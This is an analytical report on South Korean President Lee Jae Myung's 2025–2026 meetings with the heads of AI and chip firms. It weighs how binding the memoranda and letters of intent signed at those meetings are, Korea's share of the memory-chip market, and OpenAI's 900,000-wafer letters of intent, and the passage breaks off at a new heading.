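# South Korea's courting of frontier AI company leaders, 2025–2026

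## Who met whom, and what kind of agreements they signed

Lee Jae Myung became president of South Korea in June 2025. Since that autumn he has met the heads of several leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the processors on which most AI models run; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Nvidia is mainly their supplier, but this report covers it too because Seoul courts it in the same way, sometimes on the same day.

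Most of the meetings came with a signed document, usually a memorandum of understanding (MOU) or a letter of intent (LOI). An MOU sets out what two parties plan to do together, and an LOI sets out their intention to negotiate a contract. Neither is normally legally binding.

Lee says he wants to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, which would mean third place behind the United States and China. The presidential office has presented the meetings as one campaign for that rank. Shortly before Hassabis came to Seoul in April 2026, it named OpenAI, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank as partners Lee had sought out for this purpose, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee to Meet "AlphaGo Creator" Google DeepMind CEO on April 27*. The domestic half of the policy is an "AI expressway", which Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Chief Son Meets with S. Korean Pres. Lee*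 describes as a national project to expand AI infrastructure and data and connect them as a network. The "top three" target is loose because it isn't tied to a particular measure. The science ministry's K-Moonshot programme, which applies AI to research, has the more definite target of ranking fifth in the world for research productivity by 2030.

### The Korean side

Kim Yong-beom (spelled Kim Yong-bum on some official English pages), the presidential chief of staff for policy, speaks for the government on these deals. He briefs reporters after the meetings, and much of what the public knows about the private conversations comes from his paraphrases. He is also responsible for AI policy in cabinet, where he argued in July 2026 for treating access to AI as a basic right (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential aide says*). His office moved during the period, and Lee, who received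 visitors at Yongsan in 2025, was receiving them at Cheong Wa Dae, the Blue House, by April 2026.

Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, signs agreements with AI companies on the state's behalf. He ran LG's AI research institute before he entered government. His ministry is also responsible for the work that follows from these agreements. Its tasks include the state's purchases of AI processors, a national computing centre and the project to build Korean AI models, according to 장 (2026) in *李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*.

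A third official, Ha Jung-woo, formerly of the internet company Naver's cloud business, was Lee's first senior secretary for AI and briefed the press on the earliest of the meetings, with the asset manager BlackRock. He resigned in April 2026 to run for parliament and returned at the end of August as standing vice-chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, which sets long-term AI policy. Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament who had spent years at Google, took over his old post. The San Francisco summit of July 2026, the biggest event of the series, took place after Ha had left that post and before Lee Hae-min filled it. By 장's account, much of the coordination had by then fallen to Bae's ministry. In November a former Samsung executive became the presidential secretary for national AI policy, and 문 (2026), in *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명*, remarked that people from companies now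 held all the posts that steer AI policy in the Blue House. To handle foreign dealings separately, the committee launched a task force on global AI cooperation, headed by Ha, on 2 December 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *국가AI위, 글로벌 AI 전략협력 TF 출범…하정우 부위원장 리더 맡아 대외협력 가동*.

The chairmen of South Korea's largest conglomerates, which are family-controlled business groups, also regularly attend these meetings. They include Lee Jae-yong of Samsung, Chey Tae-won of SK, Chung Euisun of Hyundai Motor and, less often, Koo Kwang-mo of LG. Lee Hae-jin of Naver usually joins them.

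Korean companies sit in on the meetings because they own most of what is under discussion. Samsung and SK, not the state, make the memory chips that the visitors want. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman* quotes Lee telling Altman in October 2025 that the spread of AI "is impossible without semiconductors". Companies are also the larger customers. Of the about 260,000 processors that Nvidia promised Korea that month, the government was to take 50,000 and companies the rest. Ha calls the arrangement "one team". 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*, reported that Ha thinks private firms outside the United States and China cannot compete in AI by themselves, so the state should supply law, institutions and budget while companies invest and do the work.

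The president seems most useful for help with permits, which no chairman can grant. By Kim's account, Amodei told President Lee in San Francisco that regulatory approvals were the key to building data centres in Korea and asked for his help in getting them quickly. The chairmen hardly need the president for introductions, since Altman had met both Chey and Lee Jae-yong in Seoul four months before President Lee took office.

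### The meetings

Altman's visit on 4 February 2025 was purely commercial, which makes it a useful baseline. *OpenAI chief seeks Korean partners in global AI competition* (Nam, 2025) reports a partnership with the messaging company Kakao, talks with SK, and then a meeting at Samsung with Lee Jae-yong and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son. The meeting was about Stargate, the data-centre programme of up to $500 billion that OpenAI had announced with SoftBank and Oracle the month before. Altman gave no detailed answer when asked about investing in Korea's national data-centre plans. *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea's tech giants* (Fortune, 2025) attributes the trip to a search for allies after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry.

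Lee's own meetings began in New York on 22 September 2025, when he met Larry Fink, chairman of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, during his visit for the UN General Assembly. The science ministry and BlackRock signed an MOU the same day. They also agreed to set up a task force to work out the actual investments, according to Asia Business Daily's *BlackRock Chairman Meets President Lee in New York*. Nine days later, Lee met Altman at Yongsan. The chairmen of Samsung and SK also attended, according to OpenAI (2025).

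Lee met two more executives at the end of October, when the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) gathered in Gyeongju, a city in the south-east. Matt Garman, head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, came on the 29th with an investment plan. Smart City Korea's *President Lee meets with AWS CEO Matt Garman* puts the plan at more than $50 billion, which must be a slip for $5 billion, because the same page gives 7 trillion won for the plan and a total of only $9 billion for AWS and six other companies.

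Huang met Lee on the 31st, also in Gyeongju, with the chairmen of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver present. The evening before, Huang had eaten fried chicken and drunk beer with the Samsung and Hyundai chairmen at a restaurant in Seoul, and pictures of the dinner were widely seen. "I should have been there too," Lee told them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Meets with Jensen Huang, Creates Friendly Atmosphere with "Chimaek" Gathering Mention*.

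Son visited Yongsan on 5 December 2025, where Kim announced an MOU between the industry ministry and Arm, SoftBank's chip-design company (Yang, Jin and Lee, 2025, *SoftBank's Arm plans to set up chip design facility in South Korea*). Hassabis followed on 27 April 2026. He met President Lee at Cheong Wa Dae, then signed an MOU with Bae at the Four Seasons Hotel. Yi (2026) notes in *Google to open AI campus in Korea* that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go master Lee Se-dol at the same hotel ten years earlier. Hassabis also met the heads of the four biggest conglomerates, as Financial News reported the next day in *Hassabis Meets Heads of Korea's Top Four Conglomerates* (2026).

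Not every visit included a meeting with President Lee. Huang spent five days in Korea in June 2026, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia chief Huang wraps up visit to Korea focused on AI partnerships* (2026) lists Bae and the heads of SK, Hyundai, LG and Naver among the people he met, but not Lee. Altman postponed a trip planned for the following week. He came on 30 October for two days with his hardware chief and other senior staff, according to *샘 올트먼 오픈AI CEO, 삼성·SK 회동…AI·반도체 협력 강화* (박, 2026). He spoke to about 50 Samsung executives at a training centre in Yongin and met Chey in Seoul. The Korea Times' *Samsung execs meet Open AI's Sam Altman to discuss AI transformation* (2026) mentions no meeting with Lee, and the talks appear to have been company business, much like those of February 2025.

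Between those two visits, Lee travelled to San Francisco, where on 24 July 2026 he met separately with Huang, Altman, Amodei and Hock Tan, head of the chip company Broadcom. He asked each of them for more help with Korea's AI plans, according to The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs, calls for greater roles* (2026). The San Francisco AI Summit on the same day drew more than 230 people, according to the government, as reported in Nguyen's *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (2026). Companies signed a number of agreements at the summit, and The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment* describes each deal.

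| Date | Place | Who met | Form of agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Seoul | Altman; Kakao, SK, Samsung, Son (before Lee's presidency) | Company partnership with Kakao | Nam |
| 22 September 2025 | New York | Fink and Lee | MOU with the science ministry | Asia Business Daily |
| 1 October 2025 | Seoul (Yongsan) | Altman and Lee; Samsung and SK chairmen | LOIs on memory chips; MOU with the science ministry | OpenAI |
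| 29 October 2025 | Gyeongju | Garman and Lee | Investment plan from AWS | Smart City Korea |
| 31 October 2025 | Gyeongju | Huang and Lee; Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver chairmen | Promise of processors; MOU with the science ministry and Hyundai | Asia Business Daily |
| 5 December 2025 | Seoul (Yongsan) | Son and Lee | MOU between Arm and the industry ministry | Yang and colleagues |
| 27 April 2026 | Seoul (Cheong Wa Dae) | Hassabis and Lee | MOU with the science ministry | Yi |
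| 5–9 June 2026 | Seoul | Huang; SK, Hyundai, LG and Naver heads; Bae | Company partnerships | The Korea Times |
| 24 July 2026 | San Francisco | Huang, Altman, Amodei and Tan, each with Lee; then the summit | Mostly MOUs and other agreements between companies | The Korea Herald |
| 30–31 October 2026 | Seoul and Yongin | Altman; Samsung executives, SK chairman | Talks only | The Korea Times |

### Chips, processors and gigawatts

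Nearly all of these agreements concern the same few kinds of hardware, including GPUs (graphics processing units), which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the chips also turned out to suit the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs that train and run AI models.

DRAM is a computer's working memory. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. Factories make many DRAM chips at once on a thin silicon disc called a wafer, then cut them apart. The industry measures output in "wafer starts" per month, the number of blank wafers that enter production.

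High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and mounted right beside the GPU so that data reaches it quickly. AI companies badly want HBM because a GPU does no useful work while it waits for data. Samsung and SK hynix, SK's chip company, are leading makers. Because HBM is made of DRAM, people describe the same deal in either term. Lee called the October 2025 letter an agreement on HBM, while OpenAI counted it in DRAM wafers. SK hynix supplies memory to Nvidia, so some of the memory Korea exports can return inside the GPUs it buys.

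Companies size AI data centres by the electricity they draw, because power limits how many processors a site can run. The largest are measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. Kim described the data-centre plans from San Francisco as roughly 5 GW for some 2 million GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, presumably including cooling and everything else. Naver plans a 55-megawatt centre for 2027, about an eighteenth of a gigawatt (Nam, 2026, *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean firms during CEO's Seoul swing*). At the same power per GPU, it would hold about 22,000 GPUs.

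### What a signature commits anyone to

A contract creates duties that a court will enforce. A supply contract for chips would normally fix a quantity, delivery dates, and a price or a way of setting one, and a party that failed to perform would owe damages. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) normally just records a shared plan, which either side can usually drop with no consequence beyond embarrassment. A letter of intent (LOI) is narrower because it concerns a particular contract the parties hope to sign, but until they sign it, they normally have no duty to buy or sell. Whether a document is binding depends on its wording rather than its title, and even a loose MOU may contain a binding clause, for instance on confidentiality.

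Press and officials have both failed to distinguish clearly between letters of intent and contracts. Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent in October 2025. Two months later, *Larry Fink · Sam Altman · Jensen Huang… Lee meets 'AI big shots'* (Kim, Korea Economic Daily) incorrectly reported that the meeting had produced a supply "contract". *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) notes that the figure attached to the letters, 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month, was a production target, not a binding order.

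It is harder to tell how binding the San Francisco documents are. Samsung and Broadcom signed an MOU, and SK "agreed to pursue" supply partnerships with Nvidia and others, yet Kim told reporters that these were "advance contracts", commitments to buy whatever extra memory the Korean companies produced. He may be right about the buyers' intentions, since memory is scarce and they have good reason to secure it. But firm purchase orders don't usually go in an MOU, and SK hynix's own accounting leaves room for doubt. Jie notes that when SK hynix described its HBM output through 2029 as effectively accounted for, it was counting volumes still under negotiation as well as firm contracts.

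Ministries sign the MOUs about research, training and possible data centres. The agreements that mention large sums are mostly between companies, with Lee as host or witness, so the Korean state could not enforce most of them even if they were contracts.

Some of the commitments have no second signatory. AWS announced its investment plan alone, and Huang's commitment on processors began as a promise to the president. Others appear only in a briefing. After the meeting with Hassabis, Kim said the DeepMind chief had agreed to "actively consider" sending Google researchers to Korea, and also that he had "instantly accepted" a request for at least ten.

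## The presidential office's case that Korea's strategic value is rising

Kim said at the same briefing, on 27 April 2026, that leaders of the AI industry ask to see the president because Korea has competitive semiconductors, world-class manufacturing, stable infrastructure and top talent. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee: "Will AI Benefit Human Welfare and Peace?"* also quotes him calling the partnerships evidence of Korea's growing value and saying that the country is raising its strategic value "to an irreplaceable level".

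Kim attributed the visits to what Korea has, but also treated both the visits and the accompanying agreements as a sign that the AI industry can't do without Korea. In the English version of the briefing that Lee Sung Jun published as *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, the partnerships are both "proof" of rising value and "a path" to more of it. A partnership can reflect a country's strength and also add to it, so this isn't quite circular. But every new agreement then supports the argument, whatever its terms.

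Kim also weakened his own example by saying that Hassabis had come for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match, which has little to do with chips or factories. He denied that the meeting had anything to do with Google's wish to take Korean map data abroad.

### From parts supplier to four roles

Six weeks later Kim set out a fuller version in a Facebook post about "Project Trinity", which combines semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", or AI that runs robots and other machines. As Moon (2026) reports in *Cheong Wa Dae policy chief pitches 'Project Trinity'*, Kim thinks a country with only semiconductors is a "parts-selling country", one with only a power grid rents out servers, and one with only factories makes commodity hardware under contract. In his view, the United States, China and Taiwan each dominate one of the three fields and face growing difficulties, while Korea is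 one of the few countries with chips, power infrastructure and advanced manufacturing, so it could become the hub of the whole supply chain.

This is a better argument than the one from April, because it doesn't depend on who comes to visit. It also contains the large concession that memory chips, Korea's clearest strength, aren't enough by themselves. It therefore depends on whether the three parts strengthen one another. Kim's most concrete example was that Korean chipmakers could test new memory and packaging in data centres at home, under real operating conditions. That sounds plausible, though SK hynix built its lead in HBM before Korea had any giant AI data centres.

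President Lee went further in his speech to the San Francisco summit on 24 July 2026, *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, in which he gave Korea four roles (Lee, 2026).

The first argument is that Korea "will emerge as an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". Lee said chip factories in both the capital region and the provinces would keep production going through any crisis. He also promised a hub of data centres connected to the robots and machines that use AI in the physical world.

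In its second role, Korea would adopt AI faster than anyone else and serve as a test bed. Companies would test their systems in Korean factories, cities and logistics centres and use the resulting data to improve the systems. Lee said that "AI for All", a project for all 50 million citizens, would start towards the end of the year.

The third role is to help other countries adopt AI. Korea would do this through a Global AI Hub it is setting up with international organisations such as the World Health Organization, and through tools suited to each country's language, culture and industry. The fourth is to be a model of responsible, human-centred AI. Lee cited Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, and his idea of an "AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone has more secure rights to things like education and healthcare.

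Only the first role gives Korea something that AI companies would struggle to find elsewhere. The second offers them a keen market of 50 million people, which is welcome, but OpenAI and Google could do without it. The third and fourth seem aimed at other governments at least as much as at the executives in the hall. They may win Korea goodwill and some influence over international rules, which is worth having, but a chip buyer has no particular reason to give Korea anything in return for them.

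Kim had described Korea as already becoming irreplaceable because of the partnerships, while Lee spoke of this only in the future tense. Lee also acknowledged that the dependence is mutual, since even the most advanced chip creates new value only if demand for AI is strong.

### Memory chips

Semiconductors are the easiest of Kim's four assets to check. The table shows each maker's share of world revenue, leaving out a few small DRAM makers. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from 박's *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (2026), and the rest come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

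| Maker | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q2 2025 | DRAM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix (Korea) | 64% | 50% | 39% | 25% | 29% |
| Samsung (Korea) | 15% | 33% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| *Both Korean makers* | *79%* | *83%* | *72%* | *63%* | *67%* |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 4% | 10% | 9% |

The claim holds up well for HBM. Two Korean companies take about five-sixths of the world's HBM revenue, their combined share has grown, and Micron is the only other maker of any size. The obvious comparison is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC has 69.9% of that business and Samsung 7.2%, according to *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026), a report for the research institute of the steelmaker POSCO.

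However, TSMC holds its share alone, while Samsung and SK hynix split Korea's. Nvidia or Google can buy from Samsung instead of SK hynix. On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix told investors that its advantages "cannot be replicated in a short period of time", as Jie (2026) reports in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. But in that quarter, Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33%, while SK hynix's fell from 58% to 50%. Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead the HBM market in 2027. Korea's combined 83% share is a fair measure of how much the world relies on Korean factories, but it overstates either seller's bargaining power because neither controls the whole share.

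Korea's position in ordinary DRAM is weaker. The two companies' share fell from 72% to 63% in a year before recovering to 67%, and much of the loss went to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Counterpoint thinks CXMT may slip further as its rivals ship more HBM4, the newest and most expensive generation of HBM. But CXMT is profiting greatly from the shortage. According to 박, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, and its gross margin was almost 90%. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, thinks CXMT could become a competitor in HBM too. American AI companies may be unable or unwilling to buy from CXMT for political reasons, but its sales to phone and computer makers still leave more of other manufacturers' output for data centres.

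DRAM is extremely scarce for now. World DRAM revenue exceeded $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that revenue was nearly five times its level a year earlier, although the amount of memory shipped, measured in bits, grew only about 4%. Almost all of the increase came from higher prices. Choi Jeong-gu, an analyst at Counterpoint, says buyers now worry more about securing supply than about price. That concern would give chief executives a reason to travel.

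Korea's advantage in memory chips probably won't last indefinitely. Counterpoint expects prices to stay strong through 2027, but most of the big new factories are due to open in 2028. Buyers have also begun to protect themselves with long-term agreements, whose price ceilings already cover nearly half of the DRAM they purchase, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported by Evertiq. There are also few buyers. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) ranks Nvidia as the largest source of demand for HBM, with Google's demand growing fastest. A Korean memory maker that quarrelled with Nvidia would therefore put a good part of its business at risk.

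### Factories and infrastructure

The usual evidence for "world-class manufacturing" is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, Korea had the highest density in the world in 2024 at 1,220, ahead of Singapore (818), Germany (449) and Japan (446). IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) puts the Western European average at 267. Korea's density has grown by about 7% a year since 2019.

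China's robot density is low only because its workforce is so large, though. Robotics 24/7's *IFR report* gives China just 166 robots per 10,000 employees but around 2 million robots in total. Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world's new ones. Korea installed 30,600, according to 권's report, which puts it fourth behind China, Japan and the United States. If physical AI mainly needs a lot of experience from working machines, Korea is a medium-sized source of it.

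That experience makes factories interesting to AI companies. A language model can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of records on how machines grip, weld, carry and fail. *Partnering with Google DeepMind to Make a Leap Forward* (2026), an editorial in Financial News, describes manufacturing data as one of Korea's main attractions and says few countries other than China can match it. American companies probably can't count on Chinese factories to share their data, which helps Korea, though they could still go to Germany or Japan.

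Robot density is also a poor measure of how useful the data are. A welding robot on a car line repeats one programmed movement thousands of times a day, and a general-purpose robot may learn very little from that. Robot density also doesn't measure how much data the owners record, or in what form. Owners such as Hyundai and Samsung have their own plans for robots and may not want to share what they know with an outsider.

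Lee's claim about fast adoption needs a similar qualification. He told the San Francisco audience that Korean companies and citizens are the fastest to embrace new technologies. The science ministry can point to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, in which Korea had the world's biggest rise in AI adoption, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026). But Korea still ranked only 18th in the share of people using generative AI, 권 reports. That share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025, when Korea ranked 25th, to 30.7% in the second.

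On infrastructure, Kim's claim in April was simply that Korea's is stable, and in June he named power in particular.

### People

Talent is the weakest item on Kim's list, although Korea does have able researchers. It files more AI patents per head than any other country, 14.31 per 100,000 people against 4.68 in the United States. It also ranked third for notable AI models released in 2025, though far behind the United States and China, for which Stanford originally counted 50 and 30. Stanford first counted five Korean models but agreed to revise the number to eight after the science ministry asked for another check, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

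Korea has difficulty keeping AI specialists, and more leave than arrive. Stanford puts the net loss at 0.36 per 10,000, which ranks Korea 35th of the 38 OECD members. 권 reports that about 11,000 Korean AI specialists, or 16% of the total, were living abroad in 2024, while the share in other fields was around 10%. About 57,000 worked in Korea, compared with 110,000 in Britain and 780,000 in the United States.

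Pay explains much of it. AI skills raise pay by about 6% in Korea, 15% in Britain and France, and 25% in the United States. Someone with a new doctorate in AI earns about 41 million won (roughly $30,000) a year in Korea and about $114,000 in the United States. The Bank of Korea blames seniority-based pay scales, which make it hard to pay more for scarce skills.

Five in six Korean researchers still work in Korea, and some of those abroad may return with useful experience. But the outflow weakens talent as a reason for visiting the president, because an American company can hire Korean researchers in California. The partnerships could even increase the outflow. Kwon warns that foreign companies may use offices in Seoul to recruit people and then move them to headquarters, and Kim himself listed recruitment among the opportunities at Google's planned campus there.

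### What the visits can show

The visits would be weak evidence that Korea is indispensable even if all four assets were strong. Executives meet with governments for many reasons, and the same companies have signed agreements with other countries, including Britain, which has no large memory maker. A meeting with the head of government and an MOU may be roughly what any rich, friendly country with an AI policy can expect.

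Sceptics can argue that the visitors come for supply, customers and capital, and there is some evidence for each. On supply, SK's chairman, Chey, told the San Francisco audience that Huang asks him for "more chips" whenever they have dinner, according to Nvidia's account of the summit.

Huang's warmest praise for Korea came in Gyeongju in October 2025, when he said that very few countries have software skills, AI technology and manufacturing all together, as Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2025) reports. In the same speech he talked about the 260,000 GPUs that his company would supply to Korea. He may well have been sincere, but a supplier who has just found such a large customer isn't a neutral judge of its prospects.

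The evidence on capital is thinner. Nguyen reports that the day after the San Francisco summit, Korea's National Pension Service signed investment MOUs with six Silicon Valley venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. These firms back technology start-ups and don't build frontier models. They also discussed putting more money into Korean start-ups, so the capital may flow both ways. The Financial News editorial accepts that Korea's memory makers give the country a crucial position, but says that the visits serve the foreign companies' own business strategies and that Korea remains a latecomer in AI.

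Kim could accept the point about supply, since it is close to his own argument that the visitors come because they need Korean chips. The search for customers is harder to reconcile with that argument. When Nvidia comes to sell processors that Korea badly wants and few others can supply, Korea is the one with limited alternatives. Many other countries can offer money. A single visit can involve all of these motives, so a count of visits can't separate them.

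The executives' compliments deserve some weight because market data partly support them. Huang said Nvidia couldn't have invented its AI supercomputers without Korea's invention of HBM, and Altman said there would have been no AI revolution without Korea. But they were on stage with Korea's president at his own summit, where they were unlikely to say anything less favorable. They were also mostly giving credit for the past, and a country that was essential to a technology's early growth can have ordinary competitors ten years later.

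The terms of the deals would be better evidence. If Korea were hard to replace, it would probably get things that other countries don't, such as earlier delivery of scarce GPUs, or research in Seoul that a company would otherwise have done in London.

### Who can refuse

A seller's bargaining power comes from being able to refuse a sale, and it depends on how scarce the goods are and how quickly the buyer could find a substitute. HBM will remain scarce and hard to replace until about 2028, although each Korean maker is a substitute for the other. But the argument from national strength is weakened by the fact that the chips belong to Samsung and SK hynix, which answer to their shareholders, and SK hynix is now also listed on Nasdaq. Lee therefore can't offer Google a shipment of HBM in return for more researchers in Seoul.

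The state's direct gain is tax revenue. In June 2026 Kim expected surplus tax revenue to exceed the 25 trillion won of an earlier supplementary budget, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbum* (2026). But if chip profits produce that surplus, the government collects it whether or not the president meets Sam Altman.

South Korea's government could in principle restrict memory exports, and buyers presumably know it, but Samsung and SK hynix would be the first to suffer. In San Francisco, Lee also promised the companies that Korea would help them build reliable AI infrastructure "under any circumstances". That promise is sensible for a country that wants long contracts, but it leaves Korea little room to threaten restrictions.

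The state controls things the chipmakers need at home, such as permits and public infrastructure. In June, Kim confirmed that the two companies, the ministries and the government were seriously discussing where to put new factories in Honam, the south-western region, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom on Samsung and SK's rumored Honam semiconductor investment* (2026). The presidential office therefore has to bargain with Korean companies before it can use the chip industry in dealings with foreigners.

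Kim gave his best answer in another Facebook post on 11 July 2026, writing that production capacity "is a corporate asset, but it is also a national strategic asset". A chip factory needs power, water, transmission lines, suppliers and skilled workers as well as an owner. Time is the scarcest resource, and the state can save it by clearing bottlenecks in permits and infrastructure. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom: "Semiconductor production capacity is the new national power"* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the state must protect the production base, not any specific company.

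The presidential office's case has some merit because a company can't move a finished factory, even though it can sell its chips anywhere. Foreign buyers therefore have to care about what happens in Korea, whoever owns the plant. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the government that decides how fast the next factory gets built. This gives Korea real influence, though it is much vaguer than a power to grant or refuse supply.

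In the July post, Kim also explained why Lee would promise to end a shortage that is so profitable for Korea. "Today's supply shortage breeds tomorrow's competitors," he wrote. Customers who can't get the best memory in time will buy somewhat worse memory elsewhere, and he named the Chinese makers, which have state support and a huge home market and can endure long periods of investment. CXMT's results since then suggest that he was right to worry. But his choice to build quickly doesn't fit very well with the claim that Korea is irreplaceable. Building quickly gives customers less reason to look for other suppliers. It also means that Korea loses some of its power over them when the new factories open. Korea could keep that power for a few more years by building slowly, but high prices would meanwhile pay for CXMT's expansion.

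## Memory chips sold to AI companies

After a visit, a memory buyer and a chipmaker may sign a letter of intent. Before any chips leave Korea, they must still negotiate a supply contract, and the chipmaker must find room for the order in its factories or build new ones. Korea's chip exports were at a record high by December 2026, but they seem to have come largely from contracts that Samsung and SK hynix negotiated without President Lee. The deals he had hosted were mostly still letters and memoranda.

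### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

On 1 October 2025, the day Altman met Lee at Yongsan, Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate. OpenAI said the two companies planned to expand production of advanced memory chips, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Kim, however, told reporters that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI’s Stargate project*.

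OpenAI gave a production target of 900,000 wafers a month, with no date and no promise to buy. Kim described an order for 2029 but did not say "per month". If the 900,000 wafers were for the whole year, the order would be 75,000 a month, a twelfth of OpenAI's target and about 3% of what the world's DRAM factories made in 2025. Contrary Research points out that Kim also did not say how much OpenAI would buy in the years before 2029.

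Most analysts have taken the 900,000 wafers a month in the letters as OpenAI's demand, and they are probably right. According to DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift*, both chipmakers confirmed this in their own press releases. The figure also makes no sense as a target for their total production, because it was about four-fifths of what they already made.

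The table compares 900,000 wafers a month with the industry's capacity. The HBM estimate comes from Korean newspapers, as cited in 凤凰网's *奥特曼突访韩国会见三星SK高管 为星际之门锁定HBM产能* (2026). The February 2026 figure is from Contrary Research, and the rest are from DIGITIMES.

| Capacity | Wafers a month | 900,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| World HBM | under 450,000 | over 200% |
| Samsung and SK hynix, all DRAM, autumn 2025 | 1.1–1.15 million | about 80% |
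| Samsung and SK hynix, all DRAM, February 2026 | 1.3 million | 69% |
| World DRAM, 2025 | 2.25 million | 40% |

OpenAI's demand could reach a widely reported 40% of global DRAM output, but it is more daunting when compared with HBM capacity. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* reports that the Korean press expected much of this demand to be for HBM. If all of it were, the industry would have to more than triple its HBM capacity to supply OpenAI while still meeting existing demand from Nvidia and other buyers.

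Growth in world DRAM capacity would make the order easier to fill. If capacity grew by 10% a year, 900,000 wafers would be about 27% of it by 2029, still a very large share for one company. An industry source cited by DIGITIMES thinks the 900,000 figure reflects OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years.

The cost is another reason for doubt. World DRAM revenue was about $41 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so 40% of it would have cost roughly $65 billion a year. But IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers, published an estimate at the time that valued the OpenAI deals at just over 100 trillion won ($71 billion) over four years. That figure implies that OpenAI would take far less than 900,000 wafers a month for most of the period. Prices have since risen sharply. Based on revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 40% of the world's DRAM would cost over $300 billion a year,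 while the budget for the whole Stargate programme was up to $500 billion.

### What OpenAI had ordered by December 2026

The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* emphasises that the letters weren't binding, but they still moved markets. 凤凰网 reports that SK hynix shares rose as much as 12% on the news and Samsung's 5%, adding more than $30 billion to the two companies' combined value in a day.

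DRAM contract prices also surged in the following months, and The Deep Dive suggests that the letters were a cause. This is plausible, since a phone maker that hears that one customer wants 40% of world supply has good reason to order early. But AI companies were buying more memory anyway, and nobody has separated the two effects. If the letters pushed prices up, Samsung and SK hynix earned a good deal from them without selling OpenAI anything.

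OpenAI has been slow to finish other deals of this kind. In September 2025 it announced a plan with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment. Two months later, Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the plan was still only a letter of intent (Roytburg, 2025).

The closest thing to a known OpenAI order in Korea is for memory for Titan, an AI processor that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. In March 2026 TrendForce relayed a Korean newspaper report that Samsung would be the only supplier of HBM4 for the first Titan, starting in the second half of the year. SamMobile (2026) puts the amount at up to 800 million gigabits, about 7% of Samsung's HBM output for the year. Only Nvidia and AMD would get more of Samsung's HBM4. These details came from unnamed sources, and Samsung and OpenAI have not announced a contract.

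Even if the report is accurate, the order is much smaller than the 900,000 wafers a month in the letters. If Samsung used all its DRAM wafers for HBM, delivering 7% of a year's output in six months would take about 95,000 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the amount in the letters. Samsung uses only part of its DRAM wafers for HBM, so the true figure must be a good deal lower.

The Titan order matters more to OpenAI than the order's size suggests, because having its own processor lets OpenAI deal with Samsung more directly. AI companies have usually got their HBM inside processors bought from Nvidia or AMD, which negotiate with the memory makers. Korean chipmakers also gain another big customer, which should make them a little less dependent on Nvidia.

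### Altman's return

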